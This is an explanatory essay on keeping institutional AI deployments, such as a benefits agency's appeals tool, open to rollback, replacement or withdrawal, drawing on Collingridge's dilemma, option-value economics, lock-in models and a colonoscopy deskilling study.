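# Keeping AI deployments open to revision when better ethical methods appear

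## What makes an AI deployment revisable?

A revisable AI deployment is an AI system in use that its operator can change, replace or withdraw at a cost it can bear and soon enough to matter. Institutions such as welfare agencies, hospitals and armed forces may adopt an AI system because it is their best option, while expecting that a more ethical way of doing the same work will appear later. Whether they can then revise the deployment depends on software, staff, contracts and law as much as on the AI itself. Scholars of technology have studied the general problem for decades, using the car and nuclear power as their standard cases. Military procurement, laws with expiry dates and suppliers' withdrawal of AI models offer further evidence.

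A hypothetical benefits agency hears appeals from people whose claims it has refused. Its staff are overworked and make mistakes. The agency tests a model on old appeals and finds that it makes mistakes less often than the staff do. For new appeals, the model now reads each file and recommends whether the appeal should succeed, and an employee signs off. This is better than the old process, but nobody at the agency thinks it is an ideal way to treat claimants, and the agency plans to replace it when something fairer exists.

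This is provisional adoption: taking a system into use as the best option now available, with the intention of replacing it if a better one appears. The better option need not be a better model. An ethical method is any way of making a system's conduct acceptable, or of judging whether it is. So the fairer thing might be a new training technique, a rule that no appeal fails without a hearing, an outside review of refusals, or human decision in the model's place. (What makes one of these ethically better than another is a harder question.)

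A deployment is revisable when the agency is able to change or leave the system. An agency that adopts a system provisionally may sincerely plan to leave it but have no means of doing so. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of any new technology as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he asks for both the means and the intention, the "possibility and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment". Such experiments can also teach moral lessons. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, describes people learning how their values play out in practice and how the balance between them shifts. That is one reason to expect better ethical methods to appear after a system is running.

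Nevada has something close to the imagined agency. Its employment department, DETR, contracted with Google in 2024 for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, which a human referee must then approve. The department wanted to reduce delays more than errors. Its chief information officer told Route Fifty, in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), that hiring was not really the answer because referees need specialist knowledge of state and federal law. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), a promotional document submitted for an award, put the saving in response time at up to 75%. But The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the tool was still weeks away from use in 2026, delayed by poor accuracy, so the 75% figure cannot come from ordinary operation.

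The premise that the model makes fewer errors deserves the same suspicion. Nevada's contract required state workers to judge the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten, but neither the department's submission nor the newspaper's report gives the matching figure for referees working alone, so the two can't be compared. Elsewhere the premise may be false. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs blame an automated claims tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. An agency in that position wants to stop using its tool whether or not a better method has appeared, and it needs the same means of doing so.

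### Four acts and four layers

"We can always change it" may refer to any of four different acts.

| Act | What the agency does | What it needs beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling back | Returns to an earlier version of the same system | The earlier version, still running, with its old settings |
| Modifying | Keeps the system and changes part of it, such as its instructions or the documents it reads | Access to the part at fault, and tests that would catch a new fault |
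| Replacing | Puts a different system or method in the same place | A real alternative, and a way to connect it to the work |
| Withdrawing | Stops using AI for the task | A fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the system |

Rolling back, modifying and withdrawing a system are separate abilities, and having one is little evidence of having the others. Suppose the screening model treats claimants with poor English unfairly. Rolling back helps only if an update caused the problem. Modifying the model might fix the unfairness, but it can't resolve an objection to having a machine recommend refusals at all. Withdrawing the model works only if enough people can still do the work by hand, as the agency once did.

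Nuclear waste disposal is a good example of the confusion. Most countries with nuclear power plan to bury their most dangerous waste in deep rock, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency wants this done in reversible steps, with the waste retrievable for a time. Bergen (2015), in *Reversible Experiments*, points out that these provisions let engineers revisit a step or recover a package, but only within a programme that has already chosen burial over other solutions. An agency has built the same kind of reversibility if it has excellent controls for adjusting its model but no way to run appeals without it.

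Each act can also fail at several layers. At the model layer, the supplier may have stopped offering the old version, or the fault may lie in training that the agency cannot change. Another layer is the ordinary software around the model, which fetches documents, looks up statutes and stores results. The Nevada Independent reported that Nevada's testers found the tool citing an incorrect state law and failing to gather information from all the appeal documents. Faults like these can come from the model or from the software that feeds it, and replacing the model would not fix those that come from the software.

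The third layer is the organisation, including its procedures, habits and staff skills. If the agency could not hire enough referees before the tool arrived, it is unlikely to hire them at short notice after some have left. The law is a fourth layer, because contracts bind the agency to a supplier, a changed system may need fresh approval, and claimants can challenge rulings in court. A deployment can be revised only as fast as its slowest layer allows. If a new model needs a year of approvals, revising the deployment takes a year, even if an engineer could swap the model in an afternoon.

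### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting to decide until the system's effects are clear tends not to help the agency avoid all this, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

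Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Changing the car's design and use would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the leaded petrol. The effects are obvious today, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. Later writers have split it into path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that earlier choices, even accidental ones, narrow later ones. This can end in lock-in, where a system is so hard to leave that people keep it although a better one exists. Lock-in can arise from infrastructure, institutions, money or politics. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) finds both in AI systems deployed at scale, and concludes that the timing of regulation matters as much as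 its content.

For the benefits agency, the dilemma develops over perhaps two years. In the first month it could switch the model off within a day, but it knows only how the model did on old appeals. By the end it knows which claimants the model fails, but the model is harder to switch off because referees have built their working day around its drafts. The same Nevada department did abandon another AI project at the early stage, dropping a plan to use AI for invoicing when it fell short of its promised benefits. With the appeals tool, the worry is about the later stage. "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it," state senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent.

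Getting used to a system may change how people judge it, as well as making it harder to leave. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied how people worked out new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles. They argue that a technology can alter the values by which people later judge it. If claimants and staff come to expect an appeal to take five minutes, a slower and fairer hearing could start to look like a defect. The agency would then have the knowledge Collingridge said it lacked at the start, but would judge what it knew by a different standard.

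Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses in applying it to AI. He gave up on prediction because he held that people choosing a new technology decide under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He argued that they should therefore favor decisions that are easy to correct. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little while it lasts, and they can remove those costs quickly and at little expense. Collingridge considered this rule equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

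Discovery belongs in the definition because a fault keeps harming people until someone notices it. Suppose the agency decides 1,000 appeals a month, and a fault makes it wrongly reject 20 of them (2%). If staff take six months to notice the fault and twelve more to fix it, 360 people lose appeals they should have won. Cutting the repair time to one month reduces that to 140, but 120 of those people lose their appeals in the six months before anyone notices. An agency that spends its whole budget on being able to swap models quickly, and nothing on checking outcomes, does nothing to reduce those 120 wrongful rejections.

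Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones, and distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. When nobody can predict what a remedy will cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. For the agency, this suggests starting in one office instead of statewide, keeping some appeals with human referees throughout, and paying by use where it can instead of building its own system.

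Croy's main objection is that ease of correction costs money, so the agency has to decide how much of it to buy. That depends on how often the system will fail and how badly, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. The objection seems right against the pure theory, but it has less force against an appeals tool, because the agency knows more about likely failures than a carmaker did in 1908. It can test the tool on old cases, courts will catch some errors, and Nevada found two kinds of fault before launch. Croy reaches a similar view, that most technologies fall between total ignorance and full knowledge, and that it is sensible to require only some of the alternatives under development to be easy to correct.

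In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson asks how the dilemma has worked out in practice. He argues that managing a risk requires knowing what causes it and being able to act, and that the tension between the two varies greatly from case to case. Societies have done fairly well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant; when precaution is built into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation; and when the danger comes from research that funders can pause, as with early genetic engineering. They have struggled when the way a technology does harm had yet to be discovered, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer; when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology; and when one loose name covers many different things, as Parson says "artificial intelligence" does.

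A benefits model poses both familiar and unfamiliar risks. Citing the wrong statute is a familiar error with established remedies, and a referee or a court can spot it. A computer scientist who reviewed Nevada's contract and security documents worried about a less familiar risk, that human reviewers could rely too much on the tool's decisions. Testing on old appeals will not reveal this risk because it depends on how referees behave after months of mostly correct drafts. For such conditions, Parson advises adopting controls before knowledge is complete and making them adjustable, so that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He admits that this gives technical bodies more power and raises harder questions about who holds them to account.

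### Harm that outlasts the system

All four acts change only how later claimants are treated, so a deployment can be revisable in every sense defined above without undoing the harm from earlier decisions. For example, a tenant who wrongly loses an appeal in March may lose the flat in May. Replacing the model in June does not return the flat, though the agency can still pay the arrears.

Bergen calls a technology reversible only if people can both stop using it and undo its bad consequences. Nuclear waste fails the second condition, even where a country could stop burying it tomorrow. Parson adds a similar caveat to his success stories, that letting a technology spread and cleaning up afterwards works only if nothing collapses permanently in the meantime. Van de Poel derives a list of conditions from the codes governing medical experiments, the last of which is that harm be reversed or, where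 that is impossible, compensated.

Both remedies require the agency to find the people affected, so it has to record which version of the model handled each appeal. It also needs the legal power to reopen decisions that everyone had treated as final. The ability to switch models doesn't provide either the record or the power. Van de Poel also calls for scaling up deliberately, so that an early mistake stays small. For the agency, that could mean starting with appeals where a wrong answer causes a week's delay and leaving those where someone could lose a home until much later.

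## When is the freedom to change course worth its cost?

Keeping a deployment revisable costs money. If the benefits agency keeps trained referees in reserve, or pays engineers to make its model replaceable, it has less to spend on hearing appeals. It may also never use the freedom it pays for, because a better method may never arrive. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, starting with forests and undeveloped land.

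### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development of the natural environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with one tract of land and two periods. A planner can develop the land now or preserve it, and will know more about the value of each later. Preserving the land now leaves the planner free to develop it later, while developing it now settles its use for both periods. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because the planner can decide again after learning more. Developing now is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus this option value.

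Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that even planners who don't mind risk make irreversible choices too often if they replace uncertain future benefits with their average. The average leaves out the chance to act differently once the facts are known. Fisher calls using the average this way seemingly irrational and admits to having done it too.

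Committing can still be the right choice. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits" of an action, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for waiting to be worthwhile, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, so an agency that will know no more in two years than it knows today gains nothing by waiting.

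The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to the commitment. But an agency can also commit partially, for example by sending a tenth of its appeals to a model, and economists have disagreed about whether the result still holds when that is possible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that it holds widely, and that the two genuine exceptions they discuss are probably rare in practice.

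### The agency's choice over two periods

Suppose the agency plans for two periods of equal length. The old process has a value of zero, and the present system would improve on it by *a* in each period. Before the second period, a more ethical method appears with probability *p*, and would add a gain of *g*. Switching to it costs *S* if the agency has not prepared, and a smaller amount *s* if it has. Preparation, such as keeping good records and testing a fallback, costs *c* at the start.

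| Choice | Expected value | Result if *p* = 0.4 | Result if *p* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | *a* + *pg* | 7 | 4 |
| Adopt unprepared | 2*a* + *p* · max(0, *g* − *S*) | 6 | 6 |
| Adopt prepared | 2*a* − *c* + *p* · max(0, *g* − *s*) | 7.8 | 5.7 |

The results use *a* = 3, *g* = 10, *S* = 15, *s* = 3 and *c* = 1. These numbers are invented, and the important result is how the ranking changes with them. "Max(0, ...)" means the agency switches only if the gain exceeds the cost of switching.

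With a 40% chance of a better method, prepared adoption has the highest average payoff. An unprepared agency gets 6 whether or not the better method appears, because it won't accept a switching cost of 15 to gain 10. An agency that waits gives up 3 in the first period but keeps an average later gain of 4. A prepared agency keeps the first-period 3 and gives up 1 to prepare. If the better method appears, it gains 10 minus a switching cost of 3. With a 40% chance of that net gain of 7, the average is 2.8.

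Preparing is worthwhile up to a cost *c* of 1.8. Above that, waiting does better than prepared adoption, although prepared adoption still does better than unprepared adoption until *c* reaches 2.8.

With a 10% chance of a better method, preparation brings an average gain of only 0.7, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.7. Here *c* is 1. Waiting is even worse, at 4. The agency should therefore adopt the system unprepared, knowing that it will be locked in if the better method appears. With the other numbers unchanged, prepared adoption is best when *p* is between about 14% and 67%. Above that range, the agency is so likely to replace its first system that waiting is better.

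The same numbers show the mistake that Arrow, Fisher and Henry warned about. If we ignore preparation and the agency decides today what it will do in both periods, it values waiting at 3, for one period of the present system, and adoption at 6, so it adopts. But when *p* is 0.4, waiting is worth 7 because the agency can choose again, and the extra 4 is the option value. When *p* is 0.1, the option value is only 1, so waiting is worth 4 and adoption is still better. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point against a critic who had confused the option value, which is always positive, with the net benefit of preservation, which need not be.

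Economists also use "option value" for the net advantage of waiting, which here is 7 − 6 = 1. The 4 is the value of learning for an agency that has waited. Fisher treated the two as equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. An agency should check which one a business case uses.

The length of the periods also matters. If the second period lasts five times as long as the first, the results for *p* = 0.4 become 35 for waiting, 32 for unprepared adoption and 35.8 for prepared adoption. The unprepared agency now switches, because the gain of 50 exceeds the cost of 15. So an agency that budgets one year at a time can keep a system that it would leave if it looked five years ahead.

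### Waiting or learning by use

The model assumes that a better method is equally likely to appear whether the agency waits or adopts. If better methods come only from experience with the system, waiting is worth 3 instead of 7. Economists who model AI adoption disagree about whether people learn about AI's harms by waiting or by using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. In their model, an economy can move sector by sector from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors are using the technology. The best policy is therefore to start where the damage would be smallest and add other sectors as confidence grows.

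In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows faster. The example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that an adopting sector cannot go back. Faster growth delays adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. When the damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The economists stress how uncertain the inputs are, so the 40 and 60 years shouldn't be read as forecasts.

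*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that the case for delay depends on "lab learning", in which evidence arrives without anyone using the technology. If evidence comes only from use, and adopters can go back, learning is a reason to adopt sooner. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each period it is used. Ignoring discounting, a planner who cannot learn should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If one period of full use shows whether the system is harmful and the planner can then stop, the cut-off rises to 40%. At a 35% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.65 in the second.

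When adopters cannot go back, learning by use pulls both ways. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should adopt at about two-thirds of full scale, where a planner who could not learn would adopt fully. At 28%, the planner should adopt at about 43%, where a planner who could not learn would not adopt at all. (Two formulas in Gans's 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips, so these figures follow from its stated payoffs instead.)

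This disagreement is older than AI. Critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that some information comes only from development. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this for offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out what is there. But they thought it was unusual in environmental decisions, because biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without clearing the forest. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, with the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

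The benefits agency faces both situations. Researchers elsewhere can develop fairer methods whether or not the agency adopts anything, but it can find out whether its own referees come to rely too much on the drafts only by using them. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development is needed to get the information, and the agency may need fairly little. A few months in one office would show a good deal about how referees behave, while most appeals stayed outside the system. The evidence seems to support a limited trial like this over waiting for certainty or adopting the system everywhere in order to learn.

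Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. A developer can scale a technology up but never down, and may suffer less from its harms than society does, or gain more from its success. The regulator doesn't know everything the developer knows. The policy with the best worst-case result caps how far the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. For the agency, the equivalent would be a limit on the share of appeals that the AI model handles, raised only after checks on outcomes. But the paper's model assumes that scaling up is permanent, so it cannot show the value of making it reversible.

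*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait, and varies the share of later progress that the firm's system can absorb without a costly new implementation. In one example, when that share is 20%, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. At 80%, with the same forecast of progress, full deployment rises to 0.358 and becomes the best choice. When the share is low, faster progress can strengthen the case for holding back.

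In Tewari's model, a pilot is worth its cost only if what the firm learns is still useful after the AI model changes. An agency that has worked out how to measure whether a ruling is fair keeps that knowledge, but skill in handling one AI model's quirks soon becomes worthless. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and describes the numbers as illustrative. A bigger limitation for the agency is that Tewari's model treats ease of upgrading as free, so the agency can't use it to decide how much to spend on making upgrades easier.

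The timing of the learning also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses for safety research during AI development. A later pause is better only if the extra protection it brings outweighs the protection lost in the meantime and the risk during the pause itself. In the paper's main scenario, where safety research is equally productive throughout and its results carry over fully, pausing first is best. By analogy, the agency should prepare before launch unless it has good reason to think preparing later would work much better.

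### What the sum leaves out

The two-period model assumes that the agency receives every gain and bears every cost. But the agency bears the cost of switching, while claimants receive most of the benefit from a fairer method. Suppose the agency counts only half of *g*, or 5 instead of 10. With *p* at 0.4, it values waiting at 5, unprepared adoption at 6 and prepared adoption at 5.8. It therefore adopts unprepared, although preparing would be better for everyone combined. If it counts only a quarter of *g*, it won't switch even if someone else has paid for the preparation, because the gain it counts is 2.5 and switching costs 3.

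Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem among private firms, which adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because the uses that most harm others can be the ones that cost the adopter least. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax equal to the damage that firms ignore, or a ban on the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. A tax makes little sense for a public agency, but a legislature could require the agency to prepare for a switch and give an outside body the power to order one.

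The chance of a better method also depends on whether anyone is looking for one. Suppose *p* is 0.1 because nobody is looking, and research could raise it to 0.4. Preparation alone yields 5.7, which is less than the 6 from adopting without preparation. Research alone is worth 1 before its cost, because the agency's best result without preparation rises from 6 if it adopts to 7 if it waits. Research and preparation together yield 7.8 before the cost of the research, so the agency should do both if the research costs less than 1.8. But if the research costs between 1 and 1.8, an agency that considers the two separately will reject both, and may then see the lack of alternatives as proof that it was right.

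Gans explains why there may be too little of this research. Market pressure and the rewards for beating established benchmarks concentrate work on a few AI designs, so there may be no alternative to switch to when harm appears. Nuclear power is the precedent, since military criteria shaped the choice of early designs more than safety or efficiency did. Gans recommends public funding for alternatives even while one design dominates. Public funding makes sense for appeals too, because a fairer method would help every benefits agency, but no single agency has much reason to pay for it.

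The hardest assumption to defend is that all the gains fit on one scale. A faster ruling, a correct ruling and a chance to be heard are different goods, and the agency has no agreed rate for exchanging them. But it can use the model without a precise value for *g*. Waiting and prepared adoption both capture *g*, so the choice between them doesn't depend on its size, provided that *g* is large enough to justify *s*. To decide whether to prepare when *p* is 0.4, the agency needs to know only whether *g* is more than 5.5. People who disagree about whether a proper hearing is worth 8 or 14 can still agree to prepare. At *p* = 0.1 the threshold is 13, so their disagreement affects the decision.

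Calling a harm irreversible doesn't settle how much weight it should have. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a tenant who loses a home through a referee's error under the old process doesn't get it back. The figure for *a* includes such people only as part of an average, and the people the new system helps may not be the people it harms.

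Some moral claims don't belong in the sum. If claimants have a right to a hearing, the agency cannot offset a breach of that right with quicker rulings for everyone else. Before doing the arithmetic, it has to rule out any system that denies the hearing, however high that system's *a*.

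## How does a provisional choice become hard to undo?

The two-period example assumed that changing systems would cost an unprepared agency 15 and a prepared one only 3. On launch day, the agency can still leave at almost no cost. The cost builds up afterwards, mostly through decisions that are sensible when people make them. Programmers connect more software to the system, managers rewrite procedures around its output, and budget planners come to assume the agency will keep it. The system also improves because others use it, and the staff may be losing the skill to work without it.

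### Increasing returns

Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because users find faults and engineers learn from them. Economists call this increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) uses a model to show that increasing returns can lock an economy into a technology that isn't the best available. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents an earlier version of the model and sets out its assumptions in detail.

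Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half are type R, who initially prefer A, and half are type S, who initially prefer B. Each adopter chooses whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive and keeps it. The value depends on *n*A and *n*B, the numbers who have already adopted each technology.

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
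| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R | *a*R + *r* · *n*A | *b*R + *r* · *n*B |
| Type S | *a*S + *s* · *n*A | *b*S + *s* · *n*B |

Here *a* and *b* are the starting values, and *r* and *s* are what each earlier adoption adds. Suppose an adopter's preferred technology starts at 10 and the other at 5, and each adoption adds 2. One possible run looks like this:

| Arrival | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
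| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |

The sixth adopter would have preferred B at the start but now does better with A. Every later adopter will also choose A, whatever their type, because its lead can only grow. If the third, fourth and fifth adopters had been of type S, B would have taken the whole market instead, with no change to either technology.

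The lead moves up or down by one at random until one technology is three adoptions ahead and locks in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a worked version of the model, connects this to the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one is broke. In this example, lock-in takes nine adoptions on average, and a technology that gets one adoption ahead has a two-thirds chance of locking in.

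The technology that wins may not be the better one in the long run. Suppose all adopters are of type R, and each adoption adds 2 to the value of A but would add 4 to the value of B. After three adoptions, B would be worth 17 and A would be worth 16. But the first adopter would get 10 from A and 5 from B, so they choose A. Everyone after them does the same, and B never gets the users it needs to improve. A subsidy of a little over 5 would persuade the first adopter to choose B, but after ten adoptions of A, the next person would need more than 25. Arthur likewise concludes that small taxes or subsidies stop working once a technology is far enough ahead.

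Increasing returns can also come from compatibility. In an example from an economic history encyclopedia's entry on *path dependence*, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use that gauge.

In the model, adopters cannot wait, and nobody owns the technologies, so no supplier can cut its price to catch up. Buyers of AI can wait, and suppliers do compete on price, which could weaken lock-in. But according to the 1989 article, lock-in can get worse when adopters form expectations about what others will choose.

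The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a more basic objection, that theorists had shown inferior lock-in to be possible without finding many real cases of it. They counted a choice as a failure only if people passed over an option that they could have known was better and worth the expense of choosing. This excludes choices between equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on, and choices that turned out badly but that nobody could have known were wrong at the time. They argued that proven failures are rare. Betamax's loss to VHS, for example, is not a clear case, because Sony's Betamax video recorders reached the shops first and VHS tapes had the longer recording time that many buyers wanted.

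Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is a useful check on claims of lock-in, and they would often excuse a provisional AI deployment. If an agency adopts the best system available and a fairer one appears later, they would not call it a mistake to keep the first system when switching would cost more than it would gain. But the two-period example showed that preparing for a switch can be worth the cost from the start. When it is, failing to prepare is an avoidable mistake by their own test.

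AI tools for public agencies seem likely to have increasing returns of this kind. Each benefits agency that buys an appeals tool gives its supplier more money and more examples of what goes wrong, while a fairer method that no agency uses gets neither. This is an inference from the model, and the effect would be weaker for tools that each agency has to adapt heavily to its own state's law.

### Software, records and approvals

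An agency can also lock itself in without any influence from other adopters. Suppose its model at first only reads a file and returns a draft ruling. An engineer then writes a program that copies the recommendation from the draft into the case system. Someone else uses the recommendation to sort the queue so that strong appeals are heard sooner. The statistics office starts counting reasons for refusal by the model's headings. Nobody decided to make the model hard to replace, but three pieces of software now depend on the format of its output, and a system that gave better reasons under different headings would break all of them.

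The prompts, the written instructions the model receives with each file, are fitted even more closely to the model. If the model tends to overlook late medical letters, staff add an instruction to look for them twice. After two years the prompt may hold dozens of such corrections, all aimed at one model's faults. A new model that receives the same prompt may then give late letters too much weight. It will look worse than it is until someone rewrites the prompt, which makes it hard to compare the two models fairly.

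A fairer method may also need information that the old system never collected. If the agency has stored two years of summaries but no recordings of claimants explaining themselves, it can test another summarising model on past cases, but not a method that starts from the claimant's own account.

Approvals also make a system harder to replace. Security staff and lawyers approve a particular model, connected to particular software, for a particular use. They have to repeat much of this work to recertify a replacement, while the old system usually keeps its approval as long as it doesn't change. So whenever the agency compares the two, choosing the replacement means more approval work, which has already been done for the existing system.

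Researchers have mostly described this sort of integration rather than measured it. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue that AI's wider environmental risks come mainly from its integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and less from its direct use of electricity and water. They list path dependence among the processes that make such risks worse. Their evidence, a literature review and six interviews, can show that this mechanism is plausible but not how much harder it makes a deployment to undo.

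### Doctrine

Doctrine is an organisation's official procedures and working habits. The term is military, but an appeals office also has a doctrine, found in its manual, its training course and what its staff consider a normal day.

Suppose a referee can decide four appeals a day unaided and eight with the model's drafts. With 1,000 appeals a month and 20 working days, the agency needs 13 referees without the model and seven with it. It can get from 13 to seven without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. If it later withdraws the model, seven referees can decide only 560 appeals a month. The queue then grows by 440 a month, and after six months 2,640 people are waiting. Switching the model back on will then look humane, even to people who think the rulings it drafts are unfair.

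The manual also changes, so that referees start by opening the draft instead of reading the file and calling the claimant. New referees learn to check rulings rather than write them. Managers set targets that nobody could meet by hand.

These procedures make some replacements harder to adopt than others. Another model that writes drafts would fit into the same working day, but a rule that no appeal can be rejected without a hearing would require rooms, longer appointments and people who know how to question a nervous claimant. An office organised around drafts will therefore find it easiest to adopt the ethical methods that change its work least, whether or not those are the best ones.

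### Institutional dependence

Once seven referees can do the work of 13, the agency no longer pays six salaries. The finance office spends the money on something else and plans the next year's budget around the saving. If the agency then wants to withdraw the model, it has to ask the legislature for six new posts to provide a slower service. The contract may make withdrawal even harder if it runs for several years or charges for leaving early.

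Some people will also have an interest in keeping the system, including the managers who argued for it, the team that runs it, the supplier, and perhaps a legislator who took credit for the shorter queue. They may sincerely believe in the system because they have watched it work. Most of the future claimants who would gain from a change don't know that they would, so they are unlikely to organise.

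However, opposition sometimes forms. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI, because every feedback in them pushes in the same direction. He lists lock-in among the social processes that will shape AI's spread, but he also lists movements against a technology, and he expects some trends to reverse. For the agency, opposition might come from legal aid lawyers, the referees' union or a newspaper. It therefore seems a mistake to assume that institutional dependence only grows. A scandal can end a contract that no internal review would have ended. But a scandal happens only after people have been harmed and someone has noticed, and it doesn't bring back the six referees.

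### Lost skill

An agency that still has staff who can decide appeals without AI can rely on them while it sorts out its software and contracts. If its staff have lost that ability, it can only replace one AI system with another. The best-known evidence that AI can erode people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer.

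Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the tool was on some days and off others, the researchers could see how doctors worked without it once they were used to it. They compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the tool available. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

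The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients when they worked without it afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the tool become less focused and motivated when it is off, but the study did not test this.

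On the days when the tool was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was no improvement on the doctors' rate of 28.4% before adoption. The apparent drop was too small to rule out chance. But anyone who looked only at the period after adoption would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same kind of comparison has made AI look better than it was in some earlier trials. The benefits agency could make this mistake too. To find out whether the model helps, it has to compare assisted referees with referees as they were before the model arrived, and it can't collect those earlier figures afterwards.

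The study has serious limits. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the "before" and "after" groups. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the tool to 1,382 after it, counting those with AI. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were just working faster. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if part of those centres' early success was luck. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

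Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the article does not make clear whether later patients were randomly assigned to an unaided examination. Zhou also notes that detection rates were low for the whole group, at 25.7% against an American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. Zhou's own unit tried a similar tool for three months, found no significant difference in detection, and did not keep it. This provisional adoption ended as it should, though three months gave the unit little time to become dependent on the tool.

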